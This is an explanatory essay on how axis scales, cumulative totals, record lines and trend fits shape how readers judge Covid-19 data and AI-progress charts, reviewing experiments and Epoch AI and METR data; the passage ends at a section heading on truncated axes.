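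The differences are probably less certain than Ryan and Evers report. In Study 2, 891 people gave about 3,560 ratings on each question, and the main analysis treated them as coming from 3,560 different people. Someone who considers Covid-19 very dangerous in one country will probably consider it dangerous in another, so a second rating from the same person adds less information than a rating from a new person. In the worst case, where each person's four ratings were identical, the test statistics would be half as large as reported. Those for danger and policy would fall from about 7.2 to 3.6, still well above the value of about 2 needed for statistical significance. In the smaller Appendix Study 3, the differences in danger and policy could easily be due to chance if each person's ratings were very similar, but the difference in growth is probably large enough to remain significant.

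For Appendix Study 3, Ryan and Evers had planned an analysis with a separate term for each participant, which would have dealt with the problem. They dropped the term, reasoning that it would artificially shrink the effect because each participant saw only one type of axis. This is mistaken, because a participant term is the usual way to account for several answers from one person, even when each person is in only one condition.

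Two further questions in Study 2 avoid the problem because each person answered them once, about the United States. People who saw the log graph were less inclined to increase their mask use and social distancing, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But participants had to answer "based solely on this graph", ignoring everything else they knew. In Appendix Study 3, people instead said whether they planned to wear a mask in public and spend less time around others, and the axis made no difference. Ryan and Evers attribute this to less sensitive questions. The smaller sample may also explain it, since a study of 265 people would have only about an even chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Study 2.

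### Straight lines and flattening curves

By late April 2020, growth in many countries had slowed, so their log curves were flattening while their linear curves were still climbing. People who saw the log charts might have felt reassured by the flattening or by the log axis itself. Appendix Study 1 compared participants who saw countries whose log curves were flattening with participants who saw countries, mostly earlier in their outbreaks, whose log curves were still nearly straight.

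Ryan and Evers conclude that log axes lowered judgements of growth and danger whatever the shape of the curve. Their coefficients support this for growth but not clearly for danger. If the study used the same coding as Study 2, which its margins of error suggest, people who saw log axes rated danger 0.36 points lower when the curve was flattening but only about 0.04 points lower when it was straight. The supplement tests the danger effect separately for flattening curves but not for straight ones. The difference between the two effects is also uncertain after accounting for repeated answers. The researchers acknowledge that the countries with straight curves were generally less developed, which could also have influenced the ratings.

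Many charts of AI progress show a nearly straight line on a log axis, so the countries with straight curves are the closer comparison. The results for those countries suggest that a log axis could make AI progress look slower to the public without making it seem much less dangerous, but nobody in these experiments saw an AI chart.

Log readers may also be right to rate the danger lower. A flattening log curve correctly shows that proportional growth is slowing, and someone who sees this may reasonably expect the number of new cases per day to stop rising. Ryan and Evers argue that log readers underrated the danger, because an explanatory video raised their ratings. This shows that the video brought log readers closer to linear readers, but not that the linear readers' ratings were right. Romano and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show which policy preferences are better.

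### Forecasts that do not match the ratings

If log readers expect slower growth, they should also forecast fewer cases. Ryan and Evers asked people to forecast case numbers one, three, five and ten days ahead. In Study 1A, 266 people forecast real case numbers in the United States, Singapore, Japan and Poland. In Study 1B, 403 people did the same for an imaginary outbreak. They report that log readers made larger errors in both studies.

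The preregistered analyses found no significant difference in either study. The researchers had planned to compare the groups separately on each forecast, after capping answers more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. They then decided that this left obvious outliers and wasted information, so they capped the most extreme 5 per cent at each end and analysed all the forecasts together. This is defensible because a few wild guesses can distort the results. People who saw the log chart also made larger errors again in all four countries in Study 2. But the researchers chose the new method after seeing the data, and in Study 1A the difference disappeared when they squared the errors, which gives large ones more weight. In Study 1B, the p-value was 0.036 even with the new method, which again treated each person's answers as independent.

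Most people in both groups forecast too few cases, which is consistent with exponential growth bias, but the difference between the groups varied in direction. Log readers were more likely than linear readers to overestimate in Study 1A and less likely in Study 1B. In Study 2, their forecasts were higher than linear readers' for three countries and lower for one. Log readers can therefore say that growth will be slower and still forecast more cases.

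Romano and colleagues' survey found a similar mismatch: people who saw the log chart forecast more deaths but reported, if anything, slightly less worry. People may judge danger from the shape of the curve but base numerical forecasts on the axis labels. If so, researchers cannot infer worry from forecasts. In Study 1B, however, individuals who forecast more cases tended to support stricter policies, though this is a correlation and may reflect opinions they held before seeing any chart.

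Ryan and Evers also tested the main advantage of log charts. In Appendix Study 2, 384 people saw three countries on one chart and ranked them by how soon their cases would double, then by how effective their interventions had been. Log readers were no more accurate than linear readers on either ranking. The log axis had helped the Vilnius students match one outbreak to a similar one, but that task did not require them to know what a doubling time is.

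### No effect in Canada

Of the three experiments, only the Canadian one included a group that saw no chart, and neither chart changed people's answers. Sevi and colleagues also found that reactions varied little by age, gender, education or region.

More than half of the respondents gave staying at home the maximum score of 10, but this does not fully explain the result, because a reassuring log chart could still have lowered support. The question about returning to work had no such limit. People who expected at least two more months of confinement could have named an earlier or a later date, but neither chart shifted expectations.

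Prior exposure is plausible but cannot explain why the Canadian and American results differ, because Americans had also seen many Covid-19 charts by late April and Ryan and Evers still found effects. Firm opinions are a better explanation, because the teams asked about different things. Sevi and colleagues asked Canadians about a policy they were already living under, on which experts and governments had given a clear message. Ryan and Evers asked Americans mostly about other countries, where many people would have had little to go on except the chart. If firm opinions were the reason, a chart on a newer subject should have more influence on people who have not yet made up their minds, whereas if exposure was the reason, its influence should be greatest the first few times people see such a chart.

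Romano and colleagues also asked survey respondents about policies in their own country. In the simple comparison, the axis made no detectable difference to their answers, which fits the Canadian result.

### A single risk on a linear or log scale

An axis can also affect how large a single number looks. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021) tested risk ladders, which are scales with a marker showing one person's estimated chance of dying after catching the virus. A log scale places a risk of 12 per cent higher up the ladder than a linear scale does, so the researchers expected people to see it as more serious.

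They showed 1,820 people in the United Kingdom a risk of either 12 per cent or 0.1 per cent, but analysed only the higher risk because some of the graphics contained an error. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the risk at an average of 38.9 with the linear ladder and 40.5 with the log ladder. Worry averaged 4.10 and 4.28 out of 7. Both differences were in the expected direction, but neither was statistically significant.

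Trust in the number averaged 4.22 out of 7 with the linear ladder and 4.01 with the log ladder. Freeman and colleagues call this difference small but significant in their discussion, but in their results they report a p-value of 0.06 after correcting for testing several outcomes. The effect may be real, since members of the public had said in earlier interviews that log scales might be confusing and less trustworthy, but the experiment does not establish it.

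The wording of the number had a clearer effect. People who read "120 out of 1,000" rated the risk at 43.3, compared with 36.2 for those who read "12%". Because the display stated the risk as a number, people may have paid more attention to that than to the marker's position. Readers are less able to do this with a trend chart that has no number next to its latest point.

### How large the effect could be

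The experiments used different scales, so their results are converted roughly into standard deviations here. In Study 2, the log axis lowered judgements of growth by about 0.46 standard deviations, and judgements of danger and the need for restrictions by about 0.24. With one country per chart, as in the other two teams' surveys, the effect on judgements of danger and policy was about 0.15. That is equivalent to about one person in five answering one point lower on a seven-point scale while everyone else gives the same answer.

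In Romano and colleagues' survey, log readers were also less worried, by about 0.08 standard deviations in the simple comparison. This difference is only slightly smaller than Ryan and Evers' single-country estimate, so the results are compatible with a small effect that becomes harder to detect when people answer about their own lives. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for closures, masks and the mask tax all lie within about a tenth of a standard deviation of zero, which is not compatible with a large effect on policy support, at least for a single viewing of a Covid-19 chart.

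With controls, the gap in worry between Democrats and Republicans was about seven times the unadjusted difference between readers who saw the linear chart and those who saw the log chart.

The effect on judged growth is the most reliable, because it was fairly large and appeared in every study where Ryan and Evers measured it. The effect on judged danger went in the same direction in all five of their studies that measured it, but it was smaller and may depend on the shape of the curve. All five studies come from one research team, so a replication by other researchers, with one answer per person and a control group that sees no chart, would add more than another study of the same kind. The evidence for an effect on policy support is weaker still. It comes from two of Ryan and Evers' studies, and the larger surveys in the United States and Canada found no such effect.

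## Cumulative totals and record-so-far lines

The three teams that tested log axes in spring 2020 all plotted cumulative totals, which cannot fall. The table uses an invented outbreak to show how much such a plot can hide. Its last column assumes each illness lasts two weeks.

| Week | New cases | Running total | People still ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 300 | 400 | 400 |
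| 3 | 600 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 4 | 400 | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,600 | 600 |
| 6 | 100 | 1,700 | 300 |

New cases peak in week 3 and then fall by five-sixths, while the running total rises by another 70 per cent. On a linear axis, the peak appears only as the point where the cumulative curve stops getting steeper. The total grows by 300 per cent in week 2 and 150 per cent in week 3, even though new cases double in week 3. A cumulative curve on a log axis can therefore flatten while an outbreak is still getting worse. Part of the early percentage growth comes from starting the count at zero, since even a constant 100 cases a week would double the total in the second week.

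The number of people still ill can fall, because people recover. It peaks in week 4, when new cases are already declining.

### Confusing a stock with its flow

Researchers who study such systems use "stock" for a quantity that builds up and "flow" for an amount that enters or leaves it. The usual example is a bathtub, where the water keeps rising as long as more comes in than drains out, even while someone is turning down the tap. A running total is a stock with an inflow and no outflow.

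Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don’t well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, showed 173 graduate students, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a line graph of the number of people entering and leaving a department store each minute for half an hour. All the students had taken calculus, but the questions required no calculation. More people entered than left until minute 13, and more left than entered after that, so the store was fullest when the lines crossed. It was emptiest at the end, because the later losses were twice as large as the earlier gains.

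Almost all the students could read the graph, with 96 per cent finding the minute when the most people entered and 95 per cent the minute when the most people left. But only 44 per cent knew when the store was fullest, and 31 per cent when it was emptiest. The most common mistake, made by 29 per cent, was to say that the store was fullest at minute 8, when arrivals exceeded departures by the most. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock follows the same pattern as its flow.

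They then changed the task in several ways to see whether more people would get it right.

| Change to the task | Knew when the stock was highest, without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes of data instead of 30 | 44% of 173 | 52% of 63 |
| Bars instead of lines | 52% of 63 | 69% of 64 |
| A table of numbers instead of lines | 52% of 63 | 54% of 78 |
| A bathtub instead of a store | 22% of 18 | 23% of 13 |
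| Permission to leave early once every answer was right | 19% of 37 | 16% of 32 |
| Practice at adding up a simple flow | 8% of 37 | 27% of 37 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cronin and colleagues conclude that the error does not come from poor graph reading, unfamiliar settings or lack of effort, but the evidence against some of these explanations is weaker than against others. The bathtub story was tested on groups of 13 and 18 people, too few to detect anything but a very large effect, and the effects of bars and practice both came close to significance. Still, nearly a third of the students who saw bars got the question wrong. Feedback worked slowly. Of the 27 students who learned that their first answer was wrong, four got it right on the second try, and about a fifth of the whole group never got it right, despite having up to an hour.

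In a final experiment, 282 students sketched the number of people in the store from graphs of arrivals and departures. In one version, arrivals declined but exceeded departures until the last moment, so the number of people in the store kept rising, but more and more slowly. This closely resembles a cumulative plot of a slowing trend. About one student in seven drew the number falling, and others drew it rising in a straight line.

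In all these tasks, people infer the stock from the flow, whereas someone looking at a cumulative plot sees the stock and has to infer the flow. If people also match shapes in that direction, they will take a rising total as a sign that the rate is rising. That is plausible, but Cronin and colleagues did not test it. Ryan and Evers asked people to judge future daily new cases from charts of total cases, but had no comparison group that saw daily cases.

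### Weekly and cumulative charts of Covid-19

Such comparisons are rare. Researchers evaluated few of the thousands of Covid-19 charts that people produced, according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). The most direct evidence comes from Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions*. In October 2020, they asked 1,200 Californians to rate the risks from Covid-19 to themselves, a healthy 22-year-old and a healthy 78-year-old on seven-point scales. Participants then looked at a chart of deaths in California for at least 90 seconds and rated the risks again. Half saw weekly deaths and half saw cumulative deaths, in most cases with a two-week forecast.

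Ratings rose among people who saw cumulative deaths and barely changed among those who saw weekly deaths. The difference was 0.33 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.39), or roughly a sixth of a standard deviation of the individual answers. But weekly deaths in California were falling at the time, so the two groups saw lines going in opposite directions. Either the type of chart or the direction of the line could have caused the difference.

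To separate the two, Padilla and colleagues ran a second experiment that December, when weekly deaths were rising in California and fairly flat in New York. In California, where both lines now went up, there was no significant difference between the weekly and cumulative charts. Compared with Californians who saw the weekly chart, New Yorkers' ratings rose 0.24 points less with the weekly chart and 0.16 points less with the cumulative one. The researchers conclude that the slope of the line probably caused the original effect. A cumulative plot raises perceived risk more reliably because its line can only go up or stay flat.

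This explanation fits California better than New York. The New York cumulative line was the flattest of the four, at 21 degrees compared with 34 for the weekly line, yet it raised ratings slightly more. That difference could be due to chance. The comparison between states was also not randomised, and Californians and New Yorkers were living through different epidemics. The researchers did not ask for forecasts, so the experiments do not show whether cumulative charts change what people expect to happen.

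Harman, Weinhardt and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting time-series COVID data*, studied the opposite problem, in which people see the flow when the stock may matter more. They showed 551 university students in Louisiana and Calgary a simulated outbreak, one week at a time. As in the invented outbreak above, new cases peaked in week 3 and active cases in week 4. For each week, the students rated how concerned they were about catching the virus, on a scale from 1 to 5. All saw a graph of new and resolved cases, and three of the four groups also saw active cases in some form.

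| How the students saw active cases | Concern in week 3 | Concern in week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3.88 | 3.14 |
| As a number above the graph | 3.99 | 3.40 |
| On a separate graph | 4.07 | 3.63 |
| On the same graph, with a table of all the numbers | 4.03 | 4.00 |

The students' stated willingness to take precautions, such as wearing masks and staying at home, followed a similar pattern. Giving them the number of active cases was not enough to stop concern from falling with new cases; only the last display did so. Harman and colleagues credit the shared scale, on which the line for active cases was far above the line for new ones, but this display also included the table, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Lower concern in week 4 was not necessarily a mistake, either. The researchers equate risk with the number of active cases, but some people counted as active cases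 may be isolating or no longer infectious, and a fall in new cases is good news about the coming weeks.

### Installed AI chips

Running totals are also common in charts about AI. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, charts the total computing capacity of the AI chips sold since 2022. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports a total equivalent to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. The quarterly estimates behind the chart can be added up to show either the capacity sold each quarter or the running total.

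| Quarter | Added (millions of H100-equivalents) | Growth in additions | Running total (millions) | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 1.36 | 22% | 5.0 | 38% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.90 | 40% | 6.9 | 38% |
| Q1 2025 | 2.72 | 43% | 9.6 | 40% |
| Q2 2025 | 3.05 | 12% | 12.6 | 32% |
| Q3 2025 | 3.89 | 28% | 16.5 | 31% |

The total grew by 31 to 40 per cent every quarter, while growth in quarterly sales varied between 12 and 43 per cent. The total showed little of the slowdown in the second quarter of 2025. If sales had then stayed at 3.89 million a quarter, the total would still have nearly doubled over the following year.

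The two versions also give different growth rates. Over the year to the third quarter of 2025, the total grew 3.3-fold and quarterly additions 2.9-fold. Epoch AI's caption says total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, but its researchers fitted that trend to quarterly sales. This would make no difference if growth were steadily exponential, because additions and the total would eventually grow at the same rate, but chip sales have not been that steady. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that new capacity was doubling every nine months. Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

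Both versions rise steeply, so if Padilla and colleagues are right about slope, switching between them would probably not change how alarming the chart looks. The choice would matter much more if sales began to fall.

Readers who want to know how much AI the world can run need the total, because chips bought last year can still train and run AI models this year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes the total quantity of chips as a key factor in what the field can do. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out that this stock can grow for years even if spending stays flat, so readers need to see the chips added in each period to tell whether the build-out is speeding up.

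But cumulative sales only approximate working capacity. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, and expects this to make little difference while sales grow so fast. Delays in installing chips matter more. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million would have been running if installation took three months, and about 12 million if it took six.

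### AI incidents

A running total is harder to justify for AI incidents, because a chatbot's error in 2023 does not add to this year's danger the way an old chip adds to capacity. The AI Incident Database, which collects media reports of harm involving AI, charts the growth of its records. It numbers incidents consecutively, and Atherton (2026) reports that the numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026. That figure indicates how many documented cases researchers can study, but it would have risen even if incidents had become rarer.

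An annual chart of recorded incidents rises steeply, as a cumulative one does. The database lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, reports growth of 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024.

Annual and monthly charts of incidents have their own weakness because reports arrive late. If the chart uses the date of the incident, the latest periods will look too low until late reports are added. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that even counts for past years keep changing. If the chart uses the date when editors added the incident, their working habits can produce a surge. The database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, including a batch from Kosovo and others that editors found in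 older reporting.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a separate monitor based on news reports. In early December 2026, its site listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. The monthly count had reached 435 at the start of the year, after several months averaging above 300. According to the site, however, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. A chart of the monitor's data could therefore show a cumulative total, which can only rise, a monthly count that has risen recently, or a share of news that has fallen. The falling share does not show that AI has become safer, because the amount of AI news may have grown for unrelated reasons.

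### Records that cannot fall

A record-so-far line, like a running total, can only rise or stay flat. Suppose six AI models, released two months apart, score 50, 62, 55, 58, 60 and 70 on a test. The record goes 50, 62, 62, 62, 62, 70, which hides three releases that all scored lower than the second model. Drawing the record as steps at least shows readers the eight months without a new record. Joining the record-setting scores with straight lines makes those months look like a steady climb from 62 to 70.

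Records also depend on the number of attempts. If every model's score were a random draw from the same distribution, the second model would have a one-in-two chance of setting a record, the third a one-in-three chance, and so on. Ten models would set about 2.9 records on average and 100 models about 5.2, with no underlying improvement. AI models have improved far more than this could explain, but a growing number of releases can still make the record rise faster than the typical model improves. A lucky score also stays on the line until another model beats it.

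Epoch AI publishes a record line for the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre and puts its doubling time at seven months since August 2024. The record reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in early September 2024 and stayed there until mid-February 2025, when it jumped to 200,000. In the last quarter of 2024 alone, while the record was flat, chip companies sold 1.9 million H100-equivalents. Because the line tracks only the largest data centre, it can stay flat while capacity grows elsewhere, or rise while capacity elsewhere stagnates.

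A chart of every site would show how much smaller most data centres are than the largest. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites, which together have an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. A record-so-far line would leave out a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that has only 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the highest score on its index of cyber capabilities among open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best closed models had reached that score six to seven months earlier, so GLM-5.3 would not have moved a line showing the highest score so far by any model. But it may be the most important point on the chart for someone worried about criminals running a model on their own computers.

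For other questions, such as what the best AI system can do, the record is the right quantity to plot. A weaker new release does not make the strongest existing model less capable, so there is no reason to average the two. But this holds only while the record-holding model remains available. If a company withdrew that model, the record line would stay where it was, even though the best model people could use would be weaker.

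## Trend lines, projections and uncertainty bands

A running total or a record stops at the latest date, so either the reader or the chart's maker has to extend it to learn anything about the future.

### How people extend a trend unaided

People who forecast from a chart usually expect a rising or falling trend to continue less steeply than it has so far. Forecasting researchers call this trend damping. It overlaps with exponential growth bias, but it also happens with straight-line trends, so failure to account for compounding cannot fully explain it.

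*Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013) reports three online experiments on the cause of damping, the tendency to forecast too little growth. People looked at 50 periods of a company's figures and clicked on the chart to forecast the next eight. In the first experiment, which had 662 participants after exclusions, people damped most of the steeper trends. They forecast too much growth when a trend was already levelling off. Both errors were larger when the data were more scattered.

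Harvey and Reimers conclude that people have an expectation of how fast things normally grow and pull their forecasts towards it. They cite a 1983 study in which Israelis, who had lived through high inflation, damped their forecasts of rising food prices much less than Canadians did. The usual explanation, that people start from the last point and adjust too little for the trend, cannot account for forecasts above the trend line. The other charts in a session did affect forecasts, and people predicted more growth from the same series when those charts were steeper. But a drift towards the average of recently seen charts cannot fully explain damping, which persisted in the third experiment, where each of 965 people saw only one chart.

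Damping can be sensible because real-world growth often runs into limits. Harvey and Reimers cite a comparison of 1,001 real data series in which damping the trend made longer-range statistical forecasts more accurate. A later comparison of 3,003 series had the same result. In the experiments, damping counted as an error because the researchers had generated the data from a trend that continued. A chart alone cannot show whether a reader who expects AI progress to fall below its trend line is right.

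The way a chart marks its data also matters a little. *Bars, lines and points* (Reimers and Harvey, 2022) compared forecasts that more than 4,000 people made from different types of chart. With rising trends, forecasts were lowest from bars, higher from lines and highest from unconnected points. The type of chart explained about 3 per cent of the variation in forecasts, and less when the researchers included outliers. With every type of chart, people damped the trend, meaning they forecast less change than it implied. Bars did not simply strengthen this damping, because they also lowered forecasts of falling trends. *The influence of graphical format on judgmental forecasting accuracy* (Theocharis, Smith and Harvey) found that when data had no trend, people's forecasts stayed too close to the last data point, especially when a line connected the points.

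### Judging a line that someone else has drawn

People are fairly good at seeing the slope of data, which makes misjudged slopes a less likely cause of damping. In *Regression by Eye*, Correll and Heer (2017) found that people estimate trends accurately in many standard charts, although outliers and bars can mislead them. When people do err, they may even see too steep a slope. In *Beware of Validation by Eye* (Braun, Chang and colleagues, 2024), 64 people adjusted a line to fit 100 scattered points. The correct slopes ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and people set the line too steep by roughly 0.04 on average.

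Another 46 people saw a line already drawn through the same points and said whether it was too steep, too flat or about right. They accepted lines that were too steep far more often than lines that were too flat. They accepted even the steepest lines, which were too steep by about 0.07, more than half the time. Braun and colleagues suggest that people judge each point's distance at right angles to the line, while the standard method measures it vertically and produces a flatter line. In a second experiment with 108 people, marking the vertical distances reduced the bias, but neither these marks nor a confidence band made people reliably better at telling good lines from bad ones.

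These scatterplots had no dates or labelled axes, so the comparison with forecasting is loose. Still, if people see a slope as slightly too steep and then forecast too little growth, they are probably lowering their forecasts because of what they expect to happen next. A chart maker who extends the line at full slope shows them more growth than they would have predicted, and they are unlikely to notice if the slope is a little too steep.

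### Adding a forecast to the chart

The October 2020 experiment that compared weekly and cumulative Covid-19 deaths in California also tested how a forecast affects perceived risk. Some participants saw only past deaths. Others also saw a two-week forecast, drawn as a single average line, an interval or several lines from different research groups. About 150 people saw each version.

Showing a single forecast line made no detectable difference compared with showing no forecast. A 50 per cent interval, the range with an estimated even chance of containing the outcome, seemed to reassure people. Their ratings rose 0.16 points less on a seven-point scale than those of people who saw no forecast (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.29). In the follow-up that December, Californians who saw six separate forecasts raised their ratings by 0.43 points, compared with an average of 0.23 for the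 five other displays, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. A modelling specialist had chosen the six forecasts, so their predictions, as well as their appearance, may have raised ratings. The forecasts also extended only two weeks. A dashed line on an AI chart that projects several years ahead could influence people far more, but this experiment cannot show whether it does.

Bands and separate lines also give different impressions of how much forecasters disagree. *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed 480 people climate forecasts either as individual lines from 9 or 22 models or as a median with a shaded band. The forecasts were clustered in the middle, evenly spread or split into two groups. People who saw bands were more likely to assume a cluster in the middle whatever the true pattern, and they perceived a narrower range of plausible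 outcomes. If half the forecasts for AI showed continued growth and half showed an early plateau, a band's centre line would fall where few forecasters expected the outcome to be.

Drawing every forecast separately clutters the chart and makes them all look equally credible. In a second experiment with 900 people, Zou and colleagues varied the thickness or opacity of nine lines to give some forecasts more weight. People still recognised the overall pattern, although very faint lines made the range seem narrower.

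Trusting a chart is different from reading it well. In *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)*, Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2022) measured both in three studies with 1,299 people. They varied the number of Covid-19 death forecasts on each chart. They describe a trade-off between trust and performance, and warn that viewers can trust confidence intervals too much.

An interval usually covers only the variation that a model can calculate, and leaves out the possibility that the model is wrong, which is often the larger worry with an extrapolation. One remedy is to state the forecaster's confidence as low, medium or high. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026), which reports three studies with 923 people, found that adding such a rating to a line chart with an interval changed non-experts' decisions. Written annotations may have less effect. *The Role of Text in Visualizations* (2024)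 found that only 50.6 per cent of people's predictions from line charts agreed with the annotation, about what chance would produce.

### Expecting a forecast to keep moving

People extrapolate from changes in forecasts, as they do from data. When an expert raises a forecast, people expect the next revision to raise it again. Hohle and Teigen (2019) called this the trend effect in *When probabilities change* and found that it persisted when people considered the forecast more deliberately.

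In the original experiments, 62 students in Oslo read about a climate scientist who had revised her predictions for the year 2100. All were told that she now expected the sea to rise by 40 centimetres. Those who read that her earlier figure was 20 thought her next would be 50 on average, while those who read that it was 60 thought her next would be 37. Students also expected changes in probabilities to continue in the same direction. After a change from 60 to 70 per cent, they expected 75 next, and after a change from 80 to 70, they expected 62.

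This looks like a mistake, because a forecaster who expects to raise her estimate later should raise it now. But people might reasonably suspect that experts change their minds too slowly. To test this, the researchers told half of the 243 Americans in their sample that the forecasts came from a computer model. In that group, 68 per cent still expected the trend to continue, compared with 73 per cent of those who read about a human expert. Only one in ten of the whole sample kept the latest forecast as their best guess.

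The direction of a revision can affect worry too. Another 78 students compared mountains that all had a yellow (moderate) landslide warning. About two-thirds thought people would worry more living below a mountain whose warning had just risen from green than below one whose warning had just fallen from red. Participants may have used the older forecast partly because they assumed the researchers had mentioned it for a reason. They also read the forecasts as text. If the effect carries over to charts, a series of AI forecasts with successively earlier dates would make readers expect a date earlier than any forecaster has given.

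### Three lines through the same points

A trend line depends on which points go into it, where the fit starts and what shape the line is given. Suppose eight AI models, released three months apart, score 100, 104, 107, 112, 115, 125, 129 and 135 on some index. The table compares three fits, each with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points that its shape allows.

| Assumed shape | Points gained per year | Largest miss | Forecast one year after the last model |
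|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 20 | 3.4 | 154 |
| A steady slope with one jump before the sixth model | 16, plus a jump of 6 | 1.3 | 150 |
| A faster slope from the fifth model onwards | 16, then 26 | 2.4 | 162 |

If each score could be wrong by four points either way, the data would not clearly rule out any of the three. The straight line has the largest miss, but it is the simplest. The other two each have an extra number to adjust, and someone chose where to put the break after seeing the scores, so both were bound to fit more closely.

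The starting point matters just as much. A straight line fitted to the fifth and later models rises by 26 points a year. Starting with the sixth reduces that to 20, because the fifth model's low score of 115 no longer pulls down the left end of the line. In a real example, the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete has recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. METR's older estimate, a doubling every seven months, is equivalent to 3.3-fold a year.

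One way to choose between curves is to hide some of the data, fit each curve to the rest and see which best predicts the hidden points. A flexible curve that has merely followed the scatter will predict them badly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* applied this test to four measures of AI progress. Three showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A single straight line was enough for the fourth. The test compares only the curves it includes, and the one that best predicts past data may not continue to hold.

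### A chart of Anthropic's models, redrawn

In November 2026, a user of the forum LessWrong examined these choices using a chart from METR. The chart plots scores for models from the AI company Anthropic, including some unreleased ones, on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a third-party summary, the index combines results from many tests into one score, even when models have not all taken the same tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and relies mostly on internal tests, so outsiders cannot recalculate it.

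The trend lines on METR's chart showed progress speeding up to about twice its earlier rate. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) worried that the chart "frames things strongly when the data could speak for itself", and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 produce several new versions. One had no trend lines. Others showed only public models, only the Opus family, or only the largest family at each date (Opus, then Mythos).

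The disagreement is mainly about Mythos, which scored far above the Opus models of the time. If Anthropic just trained a much larger model, progress could return to its old rate after a one-off jump. If AI tools were helping Anthropic's researchers work faster, the trend should become steeper. Early in 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too soon to tell, because Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain.

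By November there were later models to compare. dprkay reads METR's analysis as ruling out a jump with no change of slope, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. But dprkay found that a jump combined with a smaller change of slope also fitted well, with progress after Mythos 1.63 times as fast as before. Researchers would need time to put a better model to use, so dprkay also tried delaying the change by ten weeks, which raised the figure to 1.69.

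The fitting method can affect whether a trend appears to accelerate. According to a third-party summary, Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting a line in two pieces and comparing their slopes. If the pieces have to meet, the fit can't represent a jump and turns it into a steeper slope. In an invented series, a single six-point jump can look like growth that is 1.6 times as fast.

Dividing the models by family produced trend lines that cannot all continue. The recent Opus trend was 34.8 points a year and the Mythos trend was 27 to 29, so if both lines were extended, Opus, the weaker family, would eventually overtake Mythos. dprkay suggests that Opus was catching up by learning from Mythos's outputs, in which case its slope should flatten once it gets close. Someone who saw only the Opus chart would have no reason to expect the slope to flatten.

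A steady slope is harder to defend than the other two readings, but dprkay does not exclude it. The error bars are very large, and the apparent bend may be noise that happens to match what people already expected. dprkay's best guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times its earlier rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached about double. That guess is partly based on prior beliefs about Mythos, and someone with different beliefs could have chosen different fits. Even a steady slope on this index corresponds to exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can complete.

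### Whether to draw the line

When a chart has no trend line, readers will extend the points themselves, probably less steeply than the data suggest. Their forecasts will depend partly on whether the chart uses dots or bars and on which charts they saw before. Nobody can check these private forecasts later, whereas a printed line commits its author to a number that new data can prove wrong.

A fitted line looks as solid as the measurements it passes through, although it also depends on the author's choice of shape, starting point and models. Readers who struggle to spot a line that is slightly too steep are unlikely to notice that a jump would have fitted equally well. This problem applies mostly to charts with a single line. Drawing two or three lines, each labelled with its assumption, makes the choice visible, though the Covid-19 results suggest that several forecasts could also leave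 people slightly more worried than one.

The line provides a better test when the alternatives' forecasts are further apart. In the invented series, one model released a year later would probably be enough to tell the jump, which predicts 150, from the acceleration, which predicts 162. If scores can be wrong by four points, it would not be enough to tell the jump from the single straight line, which predicts 154. After two years the jump would predict 166 and the straight line 174, but one unusually good or bad model could still make the wrong forecast look right.

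## Axis range and the choice of what to measure

Any trend line looks steeper when the vertical axis covers a narrower range. Suppose one AI model scores 70 per cent on a test and its successor scores 75 per cent. On a bar chart with an axis from 0 to 100, the second bar is 7 per cent taller than the first. If the axis starts at 65, the second bar is twice as tall. Researchers call this truncating the axis. Darrell Huff condemned it in his 1954 book *How to Lie with Statistics* and called the results "gee-whiz graphs".

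### How much a cut-off axis exaggerates

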